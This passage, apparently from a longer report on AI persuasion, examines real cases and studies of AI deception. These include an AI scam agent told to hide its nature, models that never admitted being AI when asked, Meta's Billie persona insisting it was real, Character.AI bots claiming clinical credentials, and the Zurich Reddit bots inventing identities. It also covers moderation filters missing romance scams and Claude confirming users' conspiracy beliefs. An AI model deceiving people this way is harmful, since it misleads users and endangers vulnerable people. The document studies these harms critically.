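Scam losses are large, but nobody knows what share of them to attribute to AI. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, and that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are caught. The $75 billion includes scams in which people wrote every message. Prosecutions may not reveal AI's share either, because a court can convict a fraudster without establishing whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

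### Could a model build the trust by itself?

Gressel and colleagues tested this on 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. They told the volunteers that the study was about online relationships and would involve getting to know two people over WhatsApp. They asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for a week. One partner was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed not to reveal that it was an AI. Software split the agent's replies into short messages, added small typing errors and delayed the replies by a few minutes.

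On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the agent more overall, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been due to chance.

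This doesn't show that a model would outperform a practised criminal. The human partners took part as part of their ordinary work, whereas scam workers have months of experience and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred one of them. Installing a free app is a far smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, so 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money.

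After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. About 11 would have been right by guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some volunteers had suspected it at the time. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him, which suggests that people can have some doubts about a false identity and still accept it when they enjoy the company.

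Asking the model directly whether it was an AI offered no protection. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that an AI had written it. All three models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may answer differently.

Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them and the other two flagged about 2%, but every flag was for something irrelevant, such as a teasing compliment misclassified as harassment. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of a set of tax scams, which are full of threats. The early weeks of a romance scam consist largely of friendly conversation, which a filter can't distinguish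 from real friendship by the text alone.

### A chatbot that said it was real

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs the events from the family's account and the chat transcript, which is only about a thousand words long.

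Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently begun having bouts of confusion. He told the chatbot about the stroke. It flirted with him, said its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love and proposed meeting in person. He asked several times whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

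His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the station in the dark, and injured his head and neck. His family opened his phone the next day and found the messages. He died three days after the fall.

Meta seems to have wanted to keep people talking, and nothing suggests that anyone there wanted users to travel to invented addresses. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, and two of them said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. An internal document of more than 200 pages defined what the chatbots could say. It did not forbid them from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting, and did not require their information to be accurate.

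Meta did tell users that they were talking to an AI in a notice at the top of the conversation, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the name. The man was already confused, and a direct answer to his question probably influenced him more than the "AI" label.

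The transcript leaves little doubt about what the chatbot said, and Wongbandue's questions suggest that he cared whether it was real. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The deception is less directly linked to his death. The false invitation explains why he was out that evening, but he could have had the same fall on the way to visit a real friend.

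The error recurred when a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas four months after the death. The personas often suggested meeting without prompting and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Park and colleagues define deception as a pattern of causing false beliefs that serves some outcome other than the truth. This behavior is a good candidate, but it has not been proven that the pattern arose because it kept people talking.

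Meta declined to comment on the death. After Reuters asked about the document, the company removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children and called them erroneous. Meta had not changed the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults when Horwitz's report appeared.

### Chatbots that claim to be therapists

A chatbot with a false identity may also claim a false qualification. On Character.AI, people talk to characters that are often written by other users, and some of these characters present themselves as health professionals. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the complaint alleges that some chatbots called themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors, and gave mental health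 advice to minors without any professional degree. Ruttenberg's *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania has also sued over the app's "psychiatrist" characters, which it accuses of practising medicine without a licence.

It is harder here than in a scam to say who set the goal. A user may have written "licensed psychologist" in a character's description as part of a game. The model then has to play the part, and may name a university or claim years of experience if someone asks. The company hosts the character and offers it to other people, some of whom may take the description literally. The claim to hold a licence is false even when the advice is sensible.

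The alleged harm goes well beyond false titles. Kentucky alleged in an October 2026 filing that chatbots sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the conversations date from 2025 and that some allegedly involved children. Oberoi could not get the app to behave this way, but the company had added safety measures since those conversations, so this is little evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

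These are one side's allegations, and the allegation about false titles is separate from the one about dangerous advice. To show that the titles did damage, Kentucky would need examples of someone who followed harmful advice, or put off seeing a doctor, because the chatbot claimed to be qualified. A conversation log could show what the chatbot claimed, but would be less likely to show why the user believed it or what the user did after closing the app.

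The company has said it prominently tells users that its characters aren't real people. As with Billie, users have to weigh this general notice against what the character says about itself.

As of early December 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on Kentucky's allegations. By then, Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American firm reorganise or sell its business under court supervision. In October, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features, but the attorneys general pointed out that it did so voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse the change.

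Several states had begun investigating the company after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. In a Florida case, a mother alleges that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The allegation concerns an emotional and sexual relationship with the character, so this kind of alleged harm does not require a chatbot to claim a false qualification.

### Invented experiences in a political debate

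Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion for others to argue against, and can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers used the forum to test how well AI could persuade people who didn't know it was there. Their bots posted 1,783 comments over four months, as The Decoder reports in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

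The bots often invented a personal history. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This kind of fabrication is unusually hard to resist because readers can't check a stranger's account of an assault the way they can look up a statistic, and most people would feel cruel for doubting it.

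Bots that tailored their comments to the person they were answering had a success rate of 18%, compared with 17% for those that did not, so personal details again seem to have added little. The tailored comments did better than those of 99% of the human users in the comparison.

The success rates don't show how much the invented histories contributed, because a bot with a false biography may also have written a clearer argument than most people on the forum. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to assign the biographies at random. A delta is also a generous measure of persuasion, since people on this forum have asked to hear the other side. It records what someone was willing to say in public that day, which may not be what they believe a month later.

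Nobody is known to have lost money or changed their vote. The main harm was that people weighed testimony from witnesses who did not exist and took part in an experiment without agreeing to it. Real survivors may also be harmed, because a member who has learned that one survivor's story came from a bot has some reason to doubt the next one, even if a survivor wrote it.

Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers revealed the experiment themselves by notifying the forum's moderators, who then told its 3.8 million users. Participants had reportedly not noticed anything. A political campaign that did the same thing would have no reason to disclose it.

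The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They also said they had read every comment to check for problematic content. This makes the false biographies harder to excuse, because it means people saw them and let them through.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university opened an investigation and said the results would not be published. The success rates therefore come from a study that has not been peer-reviewed, although the comments are well documented.

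The moderators argued that the deception was unnecessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without involving anyone who had not consented (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). An offline test avoids deceiving people, but it can't show whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind, which is what the Zurich researchers wanted to know.

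### A cloned voice before a primary

An earlier political case used a recorded message rather than a conversation. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

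The evidence of who made the call and what was false in it is about as strong as it could be. It is not known whether the call kept anyone from voting, because turnout figures don't show what a particular voter would have done without it.

The recording was also much easier to expose than a chatbot would be. Everyone who answered heard the same words, so one complaint and one saved copy were enough to show what they had all been told. A chatbot could give each voter a different false reason to stay at home, and only that voter would have a copy of the conversation.

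### Fake shops, with nobody persuading

People can also lose money through a chatbot without any attempt to persuade them. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky website. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

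Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or stood on an abandoned web address that a fraudster could later take over. It also counted answers that mentioned such a site only to warn against it. Those were a minority. As Landymore reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026), 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Overall, then, about

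0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 5%

of all the answers recommended a risky site.

The chatbots did worst on questions about international delivery and regional shops, where 16% of answers included a risky site. Sometimes they invented a regional shop for a brand that has none. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

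That guarantee is fabricated, like the four-in-ten breakdown rate for washing machines. But the washing machine chatbot had instructions to sell, whereas Podqi's test gives no evidence that the chatbots gained from sending people to a fake shop, or that they would make such errors more often if they did. By the standard Chen and colleagues proposed, these look like plain errors, though they do the same harm to a shopper who loses $200.

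The persuader may be someone other than the chatbot, however. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) describes copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found them, suspects that fraudsters planted pages for ChatGPT to pick up. If so, the fraudsters set out to deceive shoppers, and ChatGPT passed on their deception without having that goal.

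The 9% figure depends heavily on what counts as risky. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft counted only links to attacker-controlled sites and found them in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. The two tests also used different questions, since most of those Netcraft describes were about how to log in to an account. Both companies sell protection against this kind of problem, which gives them some reason to prefer alarming results. But Perplexity did worst in both tests.

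Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. In Podqi's test, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so the 9% average may already be out of date.

### Why reported cases cannot give a rate of harm

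Reported cases can't reliably show what share of a system's users were harmed, because they don't give dependable figures for either the number of users or the number harmed. The number harmed is harder to find.

News reports and court papers can't show how often a companion app seriously harms its users, because we don't know what share of cases they capture. Suppose they identify 100 people whom an app seriously harmed in one month. Kentucky alleges in its complaint, citing a statistics website, that Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. For an app with 20 million users, the rate would be 1 in 200,000 if those 100 were the only cases, but 1 in 2,000 if only one harmed person in a hundred reached the public record.

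The share of cases that becomes public probably differs a great deal between kinds of harm. Wongbandue's case became known because he died, his phone held a complete transcript, and his family chose to share it. Someone who had made the same journey, found no such apartment and gone home embarrassed would probably have told nobody. A victim of romance fraud knows that the money is gone but cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages. Someone like Dana, who took the more expensive loan, may never learn that she was steered toward it.

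Counts can also be too high. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) is an entry about Wongbandue in a public database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. Such databases draw on press reports, so the entry adds no evidence to what Horwitz had already published. Several states' cases against Character.AI may also concern some of the same conversations. Some of the people in the reports would have come to harm anyway. Romance fraud was a large industry before its workers had ChatGPT, and a lonely or suicidal user may have been at risk before opening the app.

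The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail. It finds good documentation that such harms occur, but limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

Podqi's test avoids part of this problem, because it counted every answer, including the good ones. But it measured what the chatbots wrote and not what shoppers did. For shoppers who ask questions like Podqi's,

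share who lose money = share sent to a risky site × share of those who open it × share of those who pay and are cheated.

Only the first of these is known, at about 5%. If one shopper in ten opened the site and one in ten of those paid and was cheated, 1 in 2,000 would lose money. If half opened it and half of those were cheated, 1 in 80 would. Even the 5% may not apply to ordinary shoppers, because Podqi wrote the questions itself and included some of the kind that chatbots answer worst.

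## Does later regret show that a choice was harmful?

Later regret is evidence that a choice was harmful, but not proof. People regret good choices that turn out badly, and people deceived by a persuader often regret nothing because they never find out.

Suppose that Dana, who took the more expensive loan on her budgeting app's advice, learns a year later about the app's commission. She does the sums and sees that the credit union's loan would have cost her about $1,330 less. She might reason like this:

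1. I regret taking the loan.
2. My regret rests on better information than I had when I chose.
3. Without the chatbot's persuasion, I would have chosen differently.
4. So the chatbot harmed me.

Dana is right about the chatbot, but her argument needs a further premise, that the other choice would have been better for her. Her third premise is only that she would have chosen *differently*. Suppose she would otherwise have left the debt on her credit card. At $170 a month and 24% interest, she would have paid about $2,600 in interest, compared with $2,137 for the loan. The loan would then have saved her nearly $500, and she might still regret it.

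### Harm without regret, and regret without harm

The table sorts four people by whether a persuader harmed them and whether they regret what they did. Someone counts as harmed if the persuader left them with worse prospects than they would otherwise have had.

| | Regrets the choice | Does not regret it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmed** | A fraud victim who learns the truth | A deceived investor who never finds out |
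| **Not harmed** | An investor whose sound investment fails by bad luck | Someone who changes her mind after good advice |

Dana's argument applies well to the fraud victim, but not to the deceived investor, whose money may be just as badly placed. If a fraudulent site shows her false profits, she can be pleased with her investment until she tries to withdraw her money.

An investor may regret her choice even though nobody misled her. Her adviser described the risk accurately, she accepted it, and the market fell. A customer who took good advice might have planned to buy a $90 repair plan, learned that only 8 in 100 machines need a repair, and kept her money.

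A company that counted only regretful customers could badly misjudge whom its chatbot had harmed. Suppose the chatbot deceives 100 of the company's 1,000 customers, and 10 of them find out and regret their purchase. Of the 900 customers it treats honestly, 45 (5%) have bad luck and regret theirs. The company would count 55 regretful customers, only 10 of whom the chatbot harmed, and it would miss the other 90 people the chatbot harmed.

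### What people regret

Early economic theories treated regret as a comparison between results. The decision theorist David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in a paper from the same year, proposed that people care about what they get and also about what the rejected option would have given them. In a simple version, someone who gets *x* and could have had *y* has a satisfaction of

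*v*(*x*) + *R*(*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)),

where *v* is the value she puts on each result by itself. *R* is negative if *y* would have been better, which is regret, and positive if *y* would have been worse, which the theory calls rejoicing.

The formula for regret leaves out the odds a person faced and whether her adviser was honest. If she puts $10,000 into a sound fund and ends the year with $9,000, she will regret it when she sees that a savings account would have left her with $10,400. If a chatbot lures her into a terrible gamble and it pays off, she will be glad she took it. This kind of regret is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone wronged her.

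People may also regret having decided badly, whatever the result. In *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, Vravosinos quotes Sugden, who acknowledged in 1985 that regret may depend on how much people blame themselves for the original decision. In the same remark, Sugden called the neglect of this self-blame a serious obstacle for regret theory.

Early evidence on self-blame was mixed. In five experiments reported in *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan described hypothetical people who had identical gains or losses, some through their own choice and others through an arbitrary process. The findings challenged the common view that a bad result feels worse to someone who chose it. In *Regret in Decision Making*, Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) then tried to reconcile the conflicting evidence. They proposed that regret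 has two parts, one from comparing the result with the alternatives and one from blaming oneself for a poor choice, and reported new studies that supported this.

Self-blame seems closer to what matters, since it concerns how the person decided. But people who were deceived often blame themselves when the deceiver is at fault. A fraud victim may blame herself for trusting a stranger, although the stranger worked for weeks to earn that trust. Another victim may blame only the fraudster and feel angry rather than regretful, so a survey that asked only about regret might miss her.

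What people regret also depends on when they are asked. In experiments before *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994), people regretted the same misfortune more when it followed from something they did than from doing nothing. But when Gilovich and Medvec asked people about the biggest regrets of their lives, most named things they had failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec proposed that actions hurt more in the short term, while people regret inaction more in the long run.

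The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. He, Gilovich and Medvec then studied the question together in *Varieties of regret* (1998) and reached considerable agreement. Later evidence is weaker than the original. According to Silicon Canals, a large replication in 2022 supported three of the four tests it repeated, generally with smaller effects. A field study of 2,600 people in 2023 found the same shift over time, but did not find that inaction clearly dominated lifetime regrets.

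If the pattern holds for persuasion, which these studies did not test, a follow-up survey after a month would catch people who regret buying something but tend to miss people whom a chatbot talked out of seeing a doctor or applying for a job, because their regret may take years to develop.

### What counts as better information

Dana's second premise is that she knows more now than she did when she chose. She may have learned a fact that was already true at the time, such as the size of the commission or the total cost of each loan, or she may have learned only how things turned out. The unlucky investor now knows that the market fell, but nobody could have told her that when she invested. Only facts that someone could have given her at the time bear on whether a persuader misled her.

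Regret can also rest on worse information. People rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so they imagine it. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people overestimate the options they gave up, and that seeing how those options turned out may reduce their regret. A second persuader could exploit this. For example, a rival lender's chatbot might convince a borrower that her good loan was a mistake. Her regret would then come from the rival's deception and would not show that the original lender had deceived her.

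Later gladness has similar weaknesses as evidence. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines the thought that one should do something because one will be glad of it later. She thinks this is usually good reasoning. If she works on her paper tonight instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. But later gladness is only evidence that a choice was better, and several things can defeat that evidence.

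Misleading evidence can make someone glad of a choice without giving her a reason to make it. In Harman's example, someone knows that if she goes on an expedition, misleading evidence will convince her that she has made an important discovery. She would come home glad that she went, but that gladness is no reason to go. A deceived investor who admires her false profits is in much the same position, except that nobody has warned her.

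Attachment is a harder case, because the person may have all the facts. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad that the child exists. Harman argues that the girl should still wait until she is older to have a child. So even if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, it doesn't always follow that you should have that preference now. Whom we love changes over time, and this changes what we can reasonably prefer.

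A persuader can create such an attachment. Suppose a companion app persuades a lonely man to give up his weekly evening with friends. A year later he is devoted to the companion and glad he made the change. His gladness may be sincere and well informed, but it is weak evidence that the app served his interests, because it comes from the attachment the app encouraged.

Harman also asks the reverse question, whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was the best available in every way that should matter to them. This would require an aversion that works the way a parent's love does. Harman considers torture, finds no convincing case, and leaves the question open. By regret she means wishing, overall, that one had chosen otherwise. People also use the word more loosely, as when they regret what a holiday cost but would happily go again. Regret in this looser sense is even weaker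 evidence of harm.

The standard that defenders of nudging use has the same problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well in Dana's case, since she wanted to be out of debt quickly and took the slower loan. But Sunstein has acknowledged that it may not give a single answer when the influence itself changes people's preferences. The man with the companion is glad he gave up his evenings with friends, but he might have been just as glad if he had kept them.

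One could instead ask what he would have wanted before the app began to influence him, if he had known the relevant facts. This seems the better test when a persuader has a hidden goal, because the persuader has not yet shaped the answer. But it treats every change of values as suspect, including changes that come from good arguments. For a choice like Dana's, where the person's own goal stays the same and only the facts were missing, researchers can approximate this test by revealing the persuader's hidden goal and asking people to rate the advice again.

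### Separating the deception from the luck

The third premise, that the person would otherwise have chosen differently, is easiest to examine when the choice involves money. Suppose Maya has $10,000 to invest for a year, and a chatbot persuades her to put it into a property venture. The chatbot says the venture has a 60% chance of paying $20,000 and will otherwise return $5,000, but the true chance of success is 20%. The table compares the venture with what she would have chosen without the chatbot and with what she would have chosen had she known the true odds of every option.

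| Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Property venture (chosen) | 20% chance of $20,000, 80% chance of $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Savings account (without the chatbot) | $10,400 for certain | $10,400 |
| Share fund (fully informed) | 60% chance of $12,000, 40% chance of $9,000 | $10,800 |

The chatbot's false odds made the venture look as if it was worth 0.6 × $20,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $14,000. In fact, the deception cost Maya $10,400 − $8,000 = $2,400 in expected value at the moment she invested. Whatever happens after that is luck:

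| Result of the venture | Compared with savings | From the deception | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails: $5,000 | −$5,400 | −$2,400 | −$3,000 |
| Succeeds: $20,000 | +$9,600 | −$2,400 | +$12,000 |

The luck averages out to zero, since 0.8 × $3,000 equals 0.2 × $12,000, but the deception costs the same amount in both rows. If Maya loses, she will probably regret the whole $5,400, even though more than half of that was bad luck.

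If the venture succeeds, Maya is $9,600 richer and has nothing to regret. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, she has suffered process harm without outcome harm. The gain doesn't excuse the chatbot, which led her into a gamble she hadn't agreed to, one likely to halve her money. If it told the same lie to 1,000 people with independent investments of this kind, about 200 would gain and about 800 would lose. Together they could expect to have $8 million instead of $10.4 million. The chatbot told everyone the same thing and couldn't know who would win, so it would be odd to say it treated the 200 winners acceptably. Maya's luck affects how much compensation she needs, but not whether the chatbot should have lied.

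With full information, Maya would have chosen the share fund and ended up another $400 better off. Whether the chatbot is responsible for that $400 depends on its role. A chatbot selling the venture didn't cause her ignorance of share funds, but one that presents itself as a financial adviser arguably should have told her about them, which would bring the loss to $2,800.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that without the chatbot Maya would have put her money into her cousin's restaurant, with an expected value of $7,000. The chatbot's lie then raised her expected value by $1,000, but left it $2,800 lower than honest advice would have. Or suppose that a second fraudster would have sold her the same venture an hour later. Then the chatbot made no difference to her money. Considering only what she would otherwise have done would excuse both the chatbot and the fraudster,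 because either would have sold her the venture without the other. To judge the persuader's conduct, it makes more sense to ask what she would have chosen with accurate information.

An expected value also leaves out things that people reasonably care about. A cautious investor might prefer the certain $10,400 to the share fund. The people Claude persuaded to give more of their bonus to Save the Children ended up with less money, but this hardly means Claude harmed them.

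In real cases, nobody knows what a particular person would have done. Experiments can give a probability. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, a persuading chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 22.4% to 61.2%. If the chatbot put nobody off sponsored books, then

(61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2 ≈ 63%

of the people who chose one did so because of the chatbot. The other 37% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. If one of these customers regrets her purchase, neither she nor the shop can tell which group she belongs to.

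### Harm to a political interest

Maya's options are easy to compare because they all pay out in dollars. Votes can't be compared this way because people disagree about which candidate would govern better, and a researcher who classed votes for one party as harmful would be siding with the other. But a voter can be harmed in some ways regardless of which candidate deserves to win.

Suppose Ines cares most about keeping her town's hospital open. Reed, one of the two candidates for mayor, promises to keep it open. The other, Cole, has voted to close it. A chatbot that promotes Cole could influence her in several ways.

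A chatbot could tell a voter that the polling stations close at six when they close at eight. If she arrives too late, she loses her say in the election, whichever candidate she would have chosen. This is the clearest kind of political harm because we can recognize it without judging the candidates or her priorities. The imitation of Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary was an attempt at this kind of harm. If the chatbot instead used accurate information to persuade her that neither candidate deserved her vote, it would not be keeping her from voting in this sense, since staying home would be her own decision.

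The chatbot could instead tell Ines that Cole voted to keep the hospital open. That claim is false whatever one thinks of Cole, and it matters to Ines because of her own priorities. But if she would have supported Cole anyway because of his tax policy, the lie gave her a false belief without keeping her from casting the vote she wanted.

The hardest case is when Ines votes against her stated aim and the chatbot has said nothing false. It might talk at length about Cole's plans for the roads and never mention the hospital. This could be paltering, but people also change their aims for good reasons. Ines might learn that a larger hospital nearby treats emergencies more safely and decide that closing the local one is sensible. To tell the two apart, one could give her the facts the chatbot left out and ask whether she still wants to vote for Cole. If she doesn't, the chatbot led her to act against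 her interests as she sees them.

Regret is an especially poor guide when the choice is a vote. Voters may regret their choice because the winner broke a promise or a recession followed, which the chatbot could not have told them about. If a chatbot has won a voter over to a new political outlook, she will probably judge her vote by that outlook and be content with it.

The people harmed may also differ from the people the chatbot misled. One vote rarely decides an election, so Ines's vote for Cole probably makes no difference to the hospital. If the chatbot misleads enough voters to change the result, everyone in the town loses the hospital, including people who never used a chatbot and have no vote to regret.

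### People who regretted following Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of regret after real conversations. It covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. They chose these three because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

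In one of their examples, someone who values a local forest has little time, so she asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, she has acted against her own values, even though she understood the facts and her values never changed.

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly generous measure of agreement on such a short scale.

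The researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They also looked for signs that it had, such as a user saying she had acted on a false belief or regretted a message. The table combines rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
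|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, these percentages come to about 720 with signs of distorted beliefs and 270 with signs of distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in fewer than 1% of those about software.

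The clearest regrets were about personal messages. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, often to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These quotes are illustrative, because the software does not reproduce users' exact words. Some of the messages led to rejection, worse arguments or damaged relationships.

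These users had asked for the advice. They typically wrote things like "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic stresses in its summary that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction. Dana also asked for advice, but her chatbot was secretly working for a lender, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude had a comparable hidden goal.

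Dana's argument only partly holds in these cases. The users did regret what they had done. Some had learned how the other person reacted, which Claude could not have known in advance. Others objected that the message did not sound like them, a complaint they could have made even if the message had worked. But the study can't show what they would have sent without Claude, and someone who asks for help in the middle of a quarrel might have written something worse alone.

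In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or similar false accounts of their lives, and Claude had often confirmed what they already suspected. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Their losses included money, friends and health, but most still held their beliefs and had no regrets.

Users' ratings followed the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

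Regretted actions got low ratings partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one way to identify them. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that a developer who relied on users to report harm would hear about an embarrassing message but miss a delusion. Training on such ratings might then make the problem worse. But in a test of one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score replies during training, choosing the highest-scored replies to 360 artificial prompts did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. The prompts were written to invite such replies.

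In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately. Someone who sent a message on Claude's advice and regretted it the next morning would be counted only if she went back to the same conversation and said so. Other cases may have been counted by mistake, because Claude Opus 4.5 had to judge from the text alone whether a user's belief was false. Someone who has a stalker may describe it much as someone who only imagines one would.

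## How can researchers measure deception and harm?

Researchers mainly measure deception and harm by checking a persuader's claims one by one, counting the manipulative tactics in its transcripts, or comparing the choices of people who talked to it with those of a randomised control group. Claim-checking can't catch a persuader that misleads with true statements. Tactic counts don't measure how the tactics affect people. A control group shows how much a system changes people's choices, but not whether the change harmed them.

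The three ways of selling the $90 repair plan show how these measurements can disagree. Suppose that 20% of customers buy the plan when they see only a plain web page, and that the chatbot's pitches have these hypothetical results:

| Sale | False claims | Manipulative tactics | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Invented breakdown rate | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| True but one-sided | 0 | 0 or 1 | 50% |

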